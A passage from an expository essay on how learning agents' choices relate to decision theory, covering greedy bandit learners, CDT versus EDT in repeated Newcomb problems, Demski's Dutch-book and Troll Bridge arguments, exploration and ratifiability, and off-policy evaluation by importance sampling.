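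*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) works out exactly when a greedy learner fails in this way. The paper defines a *decoy* as a false model of the rewards that is right about one action's payoff but wrongly implies that this action is the best. In the two-lever example, where the safe lever pays 5 and the other pays 8, the model "5 and 4" is a decoy. If a decoy exists, the greedy learner has some chance of getting stuck on it for good. If the learner knew that the two payouts add up to 13, it could infer the 8 from the 5, and there would be no decoy. The greedy learner succeeds when each inferior action's payoff is enough to show that the action is inferior.

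*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reports, in its survey of earlier results, that greedy learners still fail with substantial probability when they begin with many samples of the levers, and so do learners that are modestly optimistic or pessimistic.

The objection therefore holds against part of the result. Making every policy optimal under some prior requires contrived priors, so an observer who can assume a more ordinary prior may rule out a great deal of strange behaviour. But ordinary priors also produce learners that never check a low estimate for an untaken action.

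When several learners are stuck like this at once, game theorists call the situation a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Each player does what is best given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs fit everything it observes, though they may be wrong about what it doesn't observe. For example, a shop owner may keep prices high for years because she expects any cut to start a price war, even though the rival shop would have done nothing. Pierpaolo Battigalli introduced the idea in 1987, and Drew Fudenberg and David Levine did so independently in 1993. Formenti (2026) explains in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* that every Nash equilibrium, where each player's beliefs about the others are correct, is also self-confirming. The converse holds if players see their own payoffs and if what they learn about the others doesn't depend on what they do. The shop example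 doesn't meet the second condition, because only a price cut would show how the rival responds to one. Formenti extends the concept to players who suspect that all their models of the game are wrong. For these players, more informative feedback still reduces the number of action profiles that can persist, but a Nash equilibrium in which players randomise may no longer be self-confirming.

### From beliefs to decision theories

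AIXI models everything except itself, treating its next action as an input from outside the world it is predicting. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that predicts its own actions along with its observations. For this agent, its own action can be evidence about the rest of the world, particularly about other agents that resemble it, so it reasons by EDT.

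In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program, each copy gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A causal agent defects. The agent that Meulemans and colleagues describe can cooperate, because it expects its copy to choose as it does. But if it thought the other player was unlike itself, it would defect, and its choices would match the causal agent's. Since both agents would always defect, neither would see what the other player does when the agent cooperates.

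Agents with different decision theories can make the same choices if their beliefs also differ, even when each agent plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly and sees the result every time.

### Two hypotheses about Newcomb's problem

Demski (2021), in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, considers a repeated version with 1 in the small box and either 10 or nothing in the big one. The predictor is perfect and foresees the action itself, whereas the predictor in Bell and colleagues' version knew only the probability of each action. Let p be the agent's probability, just before it acts, that it will take one box.

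Demski compares two hypotheses that the agent might hold. On the causal hypothesis, the contents of the box are already fixed. Taking one box is then worth 10p, because p is also the probability that the box is full, and taking both is worth 1 + 10p. On the rival hypothesis, the contents depend on the choice as if the choice had caused them, so taking one box is worth 10 and taking both is worth 1.

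| p | Causal: one box | Causal: both | Rival: one box | Rival: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

In the first row the agent is certain to take both boxes, and both hypotheses predict that it will get 1. They differ only in what they predict for one-boxing, which the agent isn't going to do. In the last row it is certain to take one box, both hypotheses predict that it will get 10, and they differ only on two-boxing. Whenever the agent knows what it will do, the hypotheses predict the same payoff for that action, so the payoff can't count against either.

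An agent that mostly believes the causal hypothesis takes both boxes, because that always looks better by 1. Taking one box as an experiment would teach it nothing, unlike trying an untried lever, which would settle the question. Once the agent has firmly decided to take one box, it is in the last row, where both hypotheses predict 10, so it has no reason to run the experiment.

If an agent takes both boxes in every round, it may follow CDT and believe the causal hypothesis, or it may follow EDT and, like learner A, underrate the option it has never tried.

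An agent that always takes one box and collects 10 may be following EDT with accurate beliefs, or it may be following CDT and believe the rival hypothesis. Demski uses "CDT" broadly, for any rule that evaluates actions by counterfactuals, whether or not those counterfactuals follow physical causation. In this sense, no record of choices and payoffs in this game excludes CDT. An observer can exclude only certain combinations of decision rule and beliefs.

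### Bets that never settle

The middle row of the table, where the agent doesn't know what it will do, looks more promising. The causal hypothesis assigns the two options values of 5 and 6, yet the agent always receives either 10 or 1. The rival hypothesis gives the right value for whichever action the agent takes, so one might expect the agent to favour it after many uncertain rounds.

Whether it does depends on how the agent learns. Demski models the agent's beliefs as prices in a market where imaginary traders bet on statements, and a hypothesis gains influence when its trader makes money. The traders might make two kinds of bet about an action.

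A *conditional bet* on two-boxing pays according to what happens if the agent takes both boxes, and is refunded if the agent takes one. A *counterfactual bet* is about what the agent would get, or would have got, by taking both boxes. It stands even if the agent takes one box, although nothing then happens that could settle it.

Suppose the causal hypothesis dominates the market and p = 0.5, so that a claim to the proceeds of one-boxing costs 5 and a claim to the proceeds of two-boxing costs 6. The rival trader's estimates of their worth are 10 and 1, so it buys the first and sells the second.

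| | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional bets | gains 5 | gains 5 |
| Counterfactual bets | gains 5, loses 5 | gains 5, loses 5 |

With conditional bets, the trader profits either way. If the agent takes one box, the claim the trader bought for 5 pays 10, and the market cancels the other trade. If the agent takes both, the claim the trader sold for 6 pays only 1.

With counterfactual bets, the trader gains the same 5 on the action the agent takes, but its bet on the other action stays in force. Once the agent has taken one box and found 10 in it, the market gives probability 1 to the box having been full. The causal hypothesis still dominates, and it implies that taking both boxes would have brought 11. The trader sold that claim for 6, so it has lost 5 at current prices. No later event will correct the price, because the agent can no longer take both boxes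 in that round. If the agent takes both boxes instead, market prices imply that the big box was empty and that taking it alone would have brought 0. The trader paid 5 for that claim, so it has again lost 5 at current prices.

The gains and losses cancel for every value of p, as long as the two stakes are equal. Demski leaves open whether a cleverer strategy would let the rival trader profit. If none does, the agent can take one box a thousand times, find 10 every time, and remain convinced that it passed up 11 each time. The causal hypothesis is consistent with the box being full whenever the agent takes it alone. It says only that the choice doesn't affect whether the box is full, which the payoffs don't test.

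Demski regards this as a failure of learning, because an agent should be able to learn what its actions are worth by trying them. Conditional bets avoid the failure here, but if the agent is certain not to take an action, all bets conditional on that action are refunded, and no trader can make money by being right about it.

### Rewards for exploring

Demski attributes a defence of the stubborn agent to Sam Eisenstat, who had favoured this kind of causal theory. Suppose the predictor fills the box if the agent takes one box as an experiment, but leaves it empty if the agent takes one box because that looks like the better choice. An agent that believes the causal hypothesis takes one box only as an experiment, if at all. It therefore finds 10 every time it takes one box, and it is right to think that it would get nothing if it took one box because that looked better.

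In that world, the agent could not learn by experiment what one-boxing from conviction pays, because the predictor responds to the agent's motive, and an agent that one-boxes as an experiment has the wrong motive. Eisenstat's predictor is like Leike and Hutter's punishing environment. It responds to everything the agent actually does as the ordinary predictor would, and differs only in what would happen if the agent did something it never does.

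The defence shows that the agent's belief is consistent with its evidence, but not that it is plausible. An agent that has seen only full boxes has no particular reason to think that its motives matter. Demski accepts that learning is impossible if the predictor really rewards experiments, but doubts that this justifies a way of learning that protects the causal hypothesis forever in the ordinary problem. A learner that gives up the causal hypothesis in the ordinary problem might go wrong with Eisenstat's predictor, and Demski leaves open how much that should count against such a learner.

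### A Dutch book against CDT

Eisenstat eventually changed his mind because of a different argument. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together are guaranteed to lose it money. Demski argues that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against any agent whose counterfactual expectation for an action differs from its conditional expectation, if the agent gives the action nonzero probability.

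*Dutch-Booking CDT* gives an early version using the Death in Damascus case. Death has predicted whether the agent will stay in the city or run, and is waiting in the predicted place. Whichever option a CDT agent leans towards, the other looks safer, so it ends up taking each with probability 0.5. When choosing, it treats Death's location as fixed and gives itself a 50% chance of survival. But it also knows that Death predicts correctly, so its chance of survival conditional on either action is zero.

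1. Along with the choice, the bookmaker offers a bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if the agent survives. By the agent's causal reckoning the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so it accepts.
2. Once the agent has acted, but before it learns anything new, the bookmaker offers it 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The agent is no longer choosing, so it uses its ordinary probabilities, which say that it won't survive. It accepts.
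3. The two payments of 3 cancel. The agent has paid 1 and received 0.5, so it is down 0.5 whether it lives or dies.

The agent can foresee the second offer but takes the first bet anyway, because the second offer will come whether or not the agent takes that bet.

Demski later reversed the order, so that the agent buys a bet before deciding and sells it back while deciding. In the repeated Newcomb problem with p = 0.5, the bet could pay 6 minus the agent's winnings if it takes both boxes, and nothing otherwise. Before deciding, the agent expects to win 1 if it takes both boxes. It therefore expects the bet to pay 5 with probability 0.5, which makes the bet worth 2.5, and buys it for 2. While deciding, the agent expects to win 6 if it takes both boxes, so it now expects the bet to pay nothing whichever choice it makes. It sells the bet back for 1, losing 1 overall.

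*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a related argument in two scenarios. In the first, an agent that follows CDT loses money on average through a single choice. In the second, the agent makes a series of choices and is certain to lose money.

Demski concludes that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones, but doesn't quite endorse EDT. In Demski's view, an agent shouldn't calculate its counterfactuals from its conditional probabilities, because agents that do so fail in the Troll Bridge puzzle.

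In the cosmic-ray case, the agent's conditional expectation for the right path is terrible, but its causal expectation is only slightly worse than for the left. A reader of the first version used this case to object that a bet large enough to tempt the agent to the right would give it a good reason to go there, so going right would no longer be a sign of damage. Demski answered with bets too small to affect the choice, on which the agent loses nine tenths of a millionth of a unit.

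That reply saves the Dutch book but makes its lesson less clear. The agent's causal expectation is the sensible one here, since the path doesn't cause the damage. The bookmaker profits because the agent's two expectations differ, but that difference doesn't show which one is wrong. Another reader blamed the agent's probabilities rather than its decision theory.

It is also unclear how much a loss in one scenario proves. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that for almost any two decision theories, there are cases where one does better on average than the other, and describes a case with successive choices where EDT predictably does worse than CDT. Demski was also unsure how much a Dutch book proves, since both EDT and CDT can lead an agent to make plans it later abandons.

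The argument is weak in any case for actions that an agent hardly ever takes. Suppose the agent takes one box with probability 0.001. Its causal expectation for one-boxing is 0.01 and its conditional expectation is 10, so the two differ by almost as much as they could. But a bet on the difference pays out only if the agent takes one box, so it is worth just under 0.01 beforehand, and the bookmaker can't charge more than that. If the probability is zero, the bet is worth nothing, and the agent can keep any counterfactual belief about one-boxing without losing money.

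## Does making the learner try every action settle the matter?

No bookmaker can profit from an agent's false belief about an action it never takes. The obvious remedy is to make the agent take every action occasionally, so that the results can correct its estimates. This works with the two levers. Learner A values the untried lever at 0, although it pays 8. If A has to pull that lever once every hundred rounds, its estimate passes 5 on the tenth pull, and A switches to that lever permanently. The remedy has stranger effects in Newcomb's problem, where an action's payoff can depend on how often the agent takes it.

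### What a learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues ask which policies a learner can converge to, meaning that its action probabilities approach fixed values. Their answer borrows the idea of ratifiability from philosophy. A decision is *ratifiable* if the chosen act still looks best after the agent has decided. They treat the policy as the decision and each action drawn from it as the act, and they define a strong and a weak version of ratifiability.

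A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if, given that the agent follows it, no available action is worth more than the ones it takes. Write q(s, a) for the true value of action a in situation s when the agent follows policy π. Then:

if π(a | s) > 0, then q(s, a) ≥ q(s, b) for every available action b

A policy is *weakly ratifiable* if all the actions it takes have the same value. This puts no condition on untaken actions, so any policy that always takes the same action in each situation is weakly ratifiable.

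How much the learner explores determines which version applies. Suppose the learner becomes greedy in the long run, so that its chance of taking the action with the highest estimate approaches 1. If its estimates also become accurate for every action, it can converge only to a strongly ratifiable policy, because accurate estimates would lead it to switch to any better action. If they become accurate only for the actions it keeps taking, the policy it converges to need only be weakly ratifiable. Bell and colleagues show that the standard update rules give accurate estimates for every action if the learner stores a separate estimate for each one, uses suitable step sizes and never stops exploring, and if the environment's response changes continuously with the policy.

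In their version of Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one under any policy, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both every time. A softmax learner that starts by choosing at random finds that one box pays 5 on average and both pay 10, so it starts taking both more often. By the time it takes one box in only a tenth of rounds, the averages have fallen to 1 and 6, and taking both still looks better. The learner's average payoff falls from 7.5 a round to 5, even though its estimates may be accurate throughout.

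A learner that doesn't explore can keep taking one box. Suppose it is greedy and starts with estimates of 10 for one box and 4 for both. It finds the opaque box full every time, and never learns that, under its policy, taking both boxes once would bring 15. If we swap the starting estimates, it takes both boxes and gets 5 a round forever, and this policy is also weakly ratifiable, like the first.

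A learner that explores less and less may or may not keep exploring forever. If it explores with probability 1/t in round t, these probabilities sum to infinity, so its experiments become rarer but never stop. If the probability is 1/t², it makes fewer than two experiments on average over infinitely many rounds. After a million rounds, either learner would look purely greedy to an observer, but only the 1/t schedule rules out convergence to one-boxing.

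Even a learner that explores forever may have more than one policy it could converge to. Suppose an agent plays against an opponent that draws its action from the same policy, and each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* a third of the time are all strongly ratifiable. In other environments the best policy isn't even weakly ratifiable. Bell and colleagues give a case where one action's reward is always 1 higher than the other's, but both rewards fall steeply as the agent moves away from an even mixture. The best policy takes the higher-reward action 50.5% of the time, and no learner of this kind can converge to it, however it explores.

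### Learners that never settle

These theorems don't guarantee that a learner converges at all. For example, an epsilon-greedy learner in the same Newcomb problem might have a step size of 0.1 and starting estimates of 10 for one box and 4 for both. Its policy is to take one box almost every time, so its rare experiments with both boxes nearly always pay 15. The eighth experiment lifts the estimate for both boxes to about 10.3, and the learner switches. But the predictor now expects it to take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty. One payoff of 5 cuts the estimate to 9.7, so the learner goes back to one box until the next experiment lifts the estimate above 10 again.

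This learner can't converge to one-boxing, yet it may take one box in nearly every round. Bell and colleagues' theorems on long-run frequencies allow for such cases. Under these theorems, a learner can keep retrying an action forever, but in a share of rounds that shrinks towards zero, if taking the action habitually brings low rewards. An observer who counted choices would classify the learner as a near-perfect one-boxer, even though two-boxing is the only policy it could converge to.

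In Death in Damascus, an even mixture of staying and fleeing is the only ratifiable policy and the best one. An epsilon-greedy learner always favours one action, so it can't converge to that mixture. It might alternate between long stretches of staying and of fleeing. It could then stay and flee equally often overall, but Death would still know where to wait at every moment.

Softmax learners can mix, and Bell and colleagues tested them on an asymmetric version in which meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0, while survival still pays 10. If the agent flees to Aleppo with probability *a*, Aleppo is worth 10 − 5*a* and Damascus is worth 10*a*. These are equal at *a* = 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy and the best one, with an average payoff of 6.67. The asymmetry makes it possible to distinguish success from the even mixing that a softmax learner with a high temperature (a lot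 of randomness) shows whatever it has learned.

In the simulations, the temperature in round n was n to the power −α, so a larger α meant faster cooling. A run counted as a success if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds; a learner that always fled would value it at 5. Bell and colleagues did 20,000 runs at each of several values of α, and 510,000 at each of several more closely spaced values between 0.5 and 0.55, to check a kink in the success curve at 0.5. The extra runs confirmed the kink, and learners converged reliably when they cooled slowly enough.

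Slow cooling doesn't always make a learner converge. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem whose only strongly ratifiable policy is an even mixture, and proved that softmax learners almost surely fail to converge on this problem, because updates near the even mixture push them away from it. They suspect the same happens in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that uses the learner's own policy, when a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10. They haven't proved this, but in five simulated runs, epsilon-greedy learners kept changing their favourite action, at longer and longer intervals.

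### Two kinds of predictor

In most philosophical versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the act itself, including the result of any coin the agent tosses. Bell and colleagues note that this turns the problem into an ordinary environment, where the response to each action doesn't depend on the agent's policy. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the average payoffs are the 9 and 6 that an EDT agent expects.

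| Average payoff | Reads the policy, agent one-boxes 90% of the time | Reads the policy, agent one-boxes 10% of the time | Foresees each act with 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Both boxes | 14 | 6 | 6 |

With either predictor, an agent's usual choice gets it 9 if it takes one box 90% of the time, and 6 if it takes both boxes 90% of the time. The predictors differ only in what the agent gets for its unusual choice, so nobody could tell them apart without the agent's experiments.

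A learning algorithm that is made to try every action can settle on taking one box if the predictor foresees its acts, but can settle only on taking both if the predictor reads its policy. An observer who saw only one setting would call the learner evidential in the first and causal in the second, even though in both it compares the average reward that followed each action.

EDT uses the average utility among agents who do *a*, and CDT uses what the average would be if something made every agent do *a*. When the predictor knows only the policy, a random draw decides which action the agent takes in a given round, and that draw is independent of what is in the box. This removes the correlation that the two theories disagree about, so the two averages are equal. Two-boxing here is therefore not evidence of CDT, because an evidential agent that knew its own probabilities would also take both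 boxes.

When the predictor foresees the draw, the learner's action still correlates with the boxes' contents. A causal theorist would take both boxes anyway, because the contents were already fixed. A learner that stores only average rewards cannot represent that reason. Its one-boxing therefore shows that it chooses by those averages, but gives little evidence about what it would do with a causal model.

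A learner can't test counterfactuals, but it can follow what psychologists call the law of effect and do whatever brought high rewards in similar problems. In *Doing what has worked well in the past*, Oesterheld (2018) shows more generally that a learner which does this in Newcomb-like problems ends up following EDT, and calls the proof trivial.

The result need not conflict with the learner that ends up taking both boxes, because "whatever brought high rewards" can refer to an action or to a whole policy. A learner that keeps one score for "always take one box" and another for "always take both" will record 10 and 5 against the policy-reading predictor, so it will take one box. Bell and colleagues point out that learners in earlier work usually assigned values to what they chose, whereas theirs choose a policy but value single actions. An observer would need to know whether a learner scores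 actions or policies to infer its decision theory from its behaviour.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a learner that keeps a set of hypotheses without assigning probabilities to all of them, and maximises its expected reward under the least favourable one. Its hypotheses can cover environments that respond to its policy, and it chose the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem.

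A policy can also be stable without being the best in applied problems where it changes its own environment, as when a route planner changes the traffic it is meant to avoid. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a policy *performatively stable* if it is optimal in the environment it produces, which is nearly the same as strong ratifiability. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods in this field retrain the policy repeatedly and reach a stable policy that isn't the best one. In the policy-reading Newcomb problem, such a result would mean getting 5 instead of 10.

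Mandal also distinguishes two tests of stability. The local test weights each situation by how often the current policy reaches it, and the global test by how often a rival policy would reach it. An algorithm can find a random mixture of policies that passes the local test, however the environment responds. But Mandal constructs a case where a mixture passes the local test perfectly while a rival policy would do substantially better. The rival's advantage lies in situations that the current policies seldom reach, so the local test gives it little weight.

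### Trying an action and choosing it

An experiment can also mislead a learner that records the result correctly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that explores at random and applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is a perfect judge of character, or can read the agent's source code. A random theft might go well, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or sees no point in punishing a one-off. But an agent whose policy was to steal wouldn't get the job.

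Suppose the job pays 10 a day, a theft adds 5, and the interviewer's chance of hiring the agent equals the agent's probability *h* of behaving honestly. Then honesty earns 10*h* a day on average, and theft earns 15*h*. For any *h* above zero, the agent correctly learns from its experiments that theft pays better, so it steals more often and *h* falls. If it ends up always stealing, it is never hired and earns nothing, although it could have earned 10 a day by always being honest.

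Exploration also has to be unpredictable to the agent. If the agent could tell that it wasn't about to explore, it could treat exploratory rounds as a special case and not apply what it learned from them to other rounds. Demski and Garrabrant suggest preventing this by having the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take.

*An environment for studying counterfactuals* describes a family of decision problems built around this difficulty. The agent receives an observation that may reveal whether it is about to explore, along with other useful facts. If it ignores the observation, exploration gives every action some probability and the agent can calculate what to expect from each, but it loses the useful facts. If it uses the observation and learns that it won't explore, some actions have probability zero, and calculating what to expect from them again means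 dividing zero by zero. The post adds that exploration doesn't help against predictors that can't tell when the agent explores. Such a predictor still expects the agent's usual choice, so a habitual two-boxer who takes one box as an experiment finds it empty.

One commenter on the post called exploration a hack, and another asked why nearly every algorithm for choosing among levers relies on it. The answer was that experiments over many rounds provide information for later ones, whereas in a single decision a random action only makes the formula well defined. That distinction seems right, and it limits how much forced exploration can help with the five-and-ten problem, where the agent may choose only once.

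### Troll Bridge

The troublesome case for exploration is a puzzle in Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent will lose 10.

In the purely logical version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic and takes the action with the highest provable payoff. The troll strikes if the agent crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent never crosses, by the following argument:

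1. Suppose arithmetic proves that crossing pays −10, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing pays something better.
3. Arithmetic then proves two different payoffs for crossing. It also proves that the agent crosses, since it can check a run of the agent's program. So it contradicts itself.
4. An inconsistency in arithmetic is what sets off the troll, so crossing really does pay −10.
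5. Therefore, if arithmetic proves that crossing pays −10, then crossing pays −10. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves that crossing pays −10.
6. The agent finds this proof, and another that the stream pays 0, so it wades.

An agent that relies on proofs has some reason to wade, because it can't prove that arithmetic is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But its certainty that the bridge would explode seems wrong. Demski shows that an agent that weighs probabilities does no better if it uses the chicken rule, which makes it take any action it gives probability zero, and the troll punishes crossings that result from that rule. Even if it would lose only a millionth of a unit in the explosion, the agent would give up the 10 units for crossing safely, because it is sure the bridge would explode.

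Making the agent cross at random now and then doesn't solve the problem, because random crossing also counts as crossing for a dumb reason, so the troll in the exploring version blows up the bridge then too. A different reason for the explosion replaces steps 2 to 4 of the argument. If the agent has proved that crossing yields −10 and wading yields 0, it will cross only if it is exploring or obeying the chicken rule, and in either case the bridge explodes. Löb's theorem then implies that the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. From then on, it crosses only to explore, and the bridge explodes each time, which confirms what it has proved.

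Demski adds that an agent that finds proofs gradually may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 per crossing, until it discovers the argument and stops. Because the bridge has not changed, an observer who assumed that the agent learns only from its payoffs could not explain why it stopped.

One commenter found the reasoning sane when put into words: an agent that crosses must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so it had better not cross. Demski replies that a chess player considering a move shouldn't assume that making it would be a sign of madness and that the rest of their moves would be terrible. The player might then avoid the move only because it looked insane, and their avoiding it would be the only reason it looked that way.

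In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski describes one way the argument can fail. If an agent's counterfactual expectations don't have to follow its proofs, it can prove that crossing yields −10 and still expect 10 from crossing. It might then cross, so step 2 fails. Crossing could therefore be a sign of causal reasoning in Demski's broad sense, but an evidential agent that hasn't yet found the proof could also cross.

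Ordinary reinforcement learners don't use proofs to choose actions, so Demski doesn't count them among the agents the puzzle affects. They still have trouble with a troll that punishes exploration. Suppose a learner explores in 10% of rounds, tossing a coin each time to decide whether to cross. If its initial estimate for crossing is high, it crosses on purpose in 90% of rounds and at random in 5%, and its average reward per crossing is 8.9. If its initial estimate is below 0, it crosses only at random, and the reward for every crossing is −10. Both learners keep trying both actions forever, and both learn the correct average for the crossings they have made. An observer who didn't know why each crossing took place would think they were using different bridges.

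### Recording what the agent meant to do

The obvious fix is to record the missing reason. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, propose stopping the agent just before it acts, noting the action it was about to take, and then choosing its action at random.

Their example is a casino with two slot machines. Which machine a gambler is drawn to depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines are blinking, and the casino has set the payouts to exploit this. Gamblers who play the machine they are drawn to win 15% of the time. Inspectors who assign gamblers to machines at random find that both machines pay out 30% of the time, which is the legal minimum. Both figures are correct, and neither gives a reason to prefer one machine. But the payout table implies that gamblers who play the machine they are not drawn to win 45% of the time.

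Standard learning algorithms did no better than choosing at random in simulations of this casino. Over 1,000 plays, one of them, Thompson sampling, fell about 150 wins short of the best possible play. A version that treated the gambler's inclination as one more observation fell 11 short. Bareinboim and colleagues' version, which also used data on gamblers who had followed their inclinations, fell only about 1 short.

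In Newcomb's problem, the same method can distinguish a perfect predictor that foresees what the agent intends to do from one that foresees what the agent does after a coin flip has overruled its intention.

| Agent intends | Coin makes it take | Payoff if the predictor foresees intentions | Payoff if the predictor foresees final acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | 10 | 10 |
| One box | Both boxes | 15 | 5 |
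| Both boxes | One box | 0 | 10 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | 5 | 5 |

The payoffs are the same for either predictor when the coin agrees with the agent, but differ by 10 when it disagrees. A record that left out the agent's intentions would mix these cases together.

Raghavan and Bareinboim's *Counterfactual Realizability* (2025) gives an algorithm that decides, from a causal diagram and a list of possible interventions, whether an experiment can sample a given counterfactual quantity. It assumes that each subject can go through a given causal process only once. Under that assumption, an experiment can sample the result of an assigned action together with the action the subject would have chosen, but not the results of both actions for the same subject on the same occasion. That second quantity still has a definite meaning, since the theory specifies a counterfactual even when no available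 experiment can measure it (*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, 2026).

For a learner with settled habits, a bigger limitation is that the experimenter randomises the act but not the intention. A committed two-boxer always intends to take both boxes, so its record covers only the lower half of the Newcomb table. An agent that has found the Troll Bridge proof never intends to cross, so all its recorded crossings are unintended, and all end in explosions. They don't show what would happen if it crossed because crossing seemed a good idea. The same problem applies to the security guard's record, since an honest agent's random thefts don't show what happens to a deliberate thief.

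The method also depends on reading the agent's intention accurately, and an agent that knows a coin will overrule it has less reason to think hard about what it would have done. Even with a perfect record of intentions, the method shows what the actions lead to rather than what the agent thought they would lead to. A CDT agent and an EDT agent that both intend to take both boxes, for different reasons, produce identical tables.

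### Actions that can't be undone

All this assumes the agent survives its experiments. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski points out that if there were a button that destroyed the world, an agent forced to explore would eventually press it. Suppose the agent explores in 1% of rounds and picks with equal probability among ten actions, one of which is pressing the button. It then has a one in a thousand chance of pressing the button each round, and a less than 1% chance of getting through 5,000 rounds without pressing it.

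Making exploration rarer over time doesn't help unless exploration eventually stops. With the 1/t schedule, the agent is still certain to press the button eventually. With 1/t², it may never press the button, but its estimates aren't guaranteed to become accurate. The endless exploration that rules out one-boxing in Newcomb's problem also makes the disaster certain. The theorem of Bell and colleagues also wouldn't apply to the situation in which the agent pressed the button, because it covers only situations that the agent visits infinitely often.

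Demski prefers an agent that runs an experiment only when the information seems worth the risk. Such an agent might learn everything except the results of actions it considers too dangerous, so its beliefs about those actions would stay as untested as those of an agent that never explored. The forager, for example, could safely learn about the unfamiliar mushroom only from someone who had already eaten one. Demski expects any proof that such an agent learns well to need an assumption that the environment contains no traps.

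## Can records of one policy show how another would have done?

An evaluator may be able to use a record of one policy's choices to work out how a different policy would have done, without trying it. Researchers call this *off-policy evaluation*, and Uehara, Shi and Kallus (2025), in *A review of off-policy evaluation in reinforcement learning*, count it among the most fundamental topics in the field. It is useful to hospitals and banks, where trying a bad policy can harm patients or borrowers. An observer could also use it to check whether a learner is wrong about an action it avoids.

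### Reweighting the record

Call the policy that produced the data the *recorded policy*, μ, and the policy under evaluation the *target policy*, π. For each of n rounds, the log gives the situation s, the action a, the reward r and the probability with which the recorded policy chose that action. The standard estimator multiplies each reward by a weight and takes the average:

V(π) ≈ (1/n) Σ [π(a | s) / μ(a | s)] × r

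The weight is larger for actions that the target policy would take more often than the recorded policy did. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) connects these methods in reinforcement learning to *importance sampling*, an older statistical technique.

Suppose a learner pulls the safe lever, which gives a reward of 5, in 90% of rounds and the other lever, which gives 8, in 10%. To estimate the average reward from always pulling the other lever, we weight each pull of it by 1/0.1 = 10 and each pull of the safe lever by 0. A tenth of the rounds then count as 80 and the rest as 0, so the average is 8, which is correct.

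The method works because the recorded probabilities cancel. If action a brings an average reward of q(a), the expected value of the estimate in any one situation is

Σ μ(a) × [π(a) / μ(a)] × q(a) = Σ π(a) × q(a)

The right-hand side is what the target policy earns. The estimator is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that estimates from individual logs may be too high or too low, but the errors average out to zero. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) explains that unbiasedness requires μ(a) to be above zero wherever π(a) is. This condition is called *coverage*, which statisticians also call overlap or positivity.

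The log must also contain anything that influenced both the choice and the reward. In the casino with two slot machines, gamblers who follow their inclinations try both machines, so coverage holds. But the log doesn't show who was drunk, and the estimator gives a 15% chance of winning for a policy of always playing the same machine, when the true chance is 30%.

### Rare actions and long sequences

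An unbiased estimate can still be useless. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, a 2023 paper on adding human judgements to logged data, gives a general formula for the estimator's variance. For a target policy that always takes one action, in a single situation, the formula reduces to

variance per round = q² (1 − μ)/μ + σ²/μ

where μ is the recorded probability of the action, q its average reward and σ² the variance of that reward. Both terms grow without limit as μ approaches zero.

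With the lever that always pays 8 and μ = 0.1, a log of 1,000 rounds gives an estimate with a typical error of about 0.8. With μ = 0.001, the typical error is about 8, as large as the true value. The log then has a 37% chance of containing no pulls of that lever, which gives an estimate of 0, about the same chance of containing exactly one, which gives 8, and an 18% chance of containing two, which gives 16.

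*Double Clipping* (2023) describes a common remedy, capping the weights. If we cap them at 100, the estimates for the rare lever vary much less, but they average 0.8 instead of 8. Another remedy, dividing by the total weight instead of by n, gives exactly 8 after a single pull, but only because the lever always pays the same. If its payoff varied, the estimate would still depend on roughly one pull.

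When a policy makes several choices in a row, the weights multiply. Suppose the recorded policy tosses a coin at each of ten forks in a road and the target policy always goes left. On average, one recorded journey in 1,024 matches the target policy, and it gets a weight of 1,024. With twenty forks, about one journey in a million matches. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this exponential growth occurs whenever the one-step weights are independent and identically distributed. If there is even one fork where the recorded policy never goes left, coverage fails for the whole journey.

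### What remains without coverage

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The recorded policy always takes the same action and averages 0.6, and the target policy takes that action half the time and a never-recorded action the other half. If the missing action pays x on average, the target policy earns

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × x

Since x could be anything from 0 to 1, the data allow any value from 0.3 to 0.8. The log would be the same whether the missing action yields 0 or 1. More rounds would make the estimate of 0.6 more precise but wouldn't narrow the range.

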